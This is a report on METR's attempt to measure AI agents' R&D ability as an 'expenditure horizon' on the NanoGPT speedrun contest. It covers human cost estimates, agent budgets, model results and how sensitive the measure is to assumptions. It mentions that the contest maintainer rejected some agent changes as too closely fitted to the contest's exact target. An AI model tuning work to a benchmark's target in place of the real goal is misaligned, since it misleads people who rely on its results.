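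METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight GPUs as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the record from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours of work and produced a total improvement of 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the work behind other records. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

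They then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds. The agents could run experiments on 32 GPUs, which accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. Training times vary by chance, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in repeated runs of their final programs. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected others as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target.

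The horizon is very sensitive to the estimate of what a 1% improvement costs people. If it costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. GPT-5.5's horizon ranges from $160 to $9,400, and at the lowest human cost it is longer than Opus 4.8's.

The estimate of $2,500 is probably too low. It leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors reported spending over the year on thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, those hours add about 28 to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two had reported for the six records. A higher human cost would make the agents look better, but it wouldn't change how much they sped up the training, which is perhaps the more dependable result.

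These models are no longer the strongest. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a separate part of the contest, on the method for adjusting a network's weights during training. Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, and the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7%. Fable 5 made about half of its progress after the first 24 hours. The results don't give an expenditure horizon because they don't compare the models' progress with the cost of human work.

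In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The expenditure horizon, for example, exists only if people eventually become better value than the agent as the budget grows. If a strong agent remains better value at every budget, there is no horizon to report. In that case, METR suggests reporting what each further 1% improvement costs when agents do the work.
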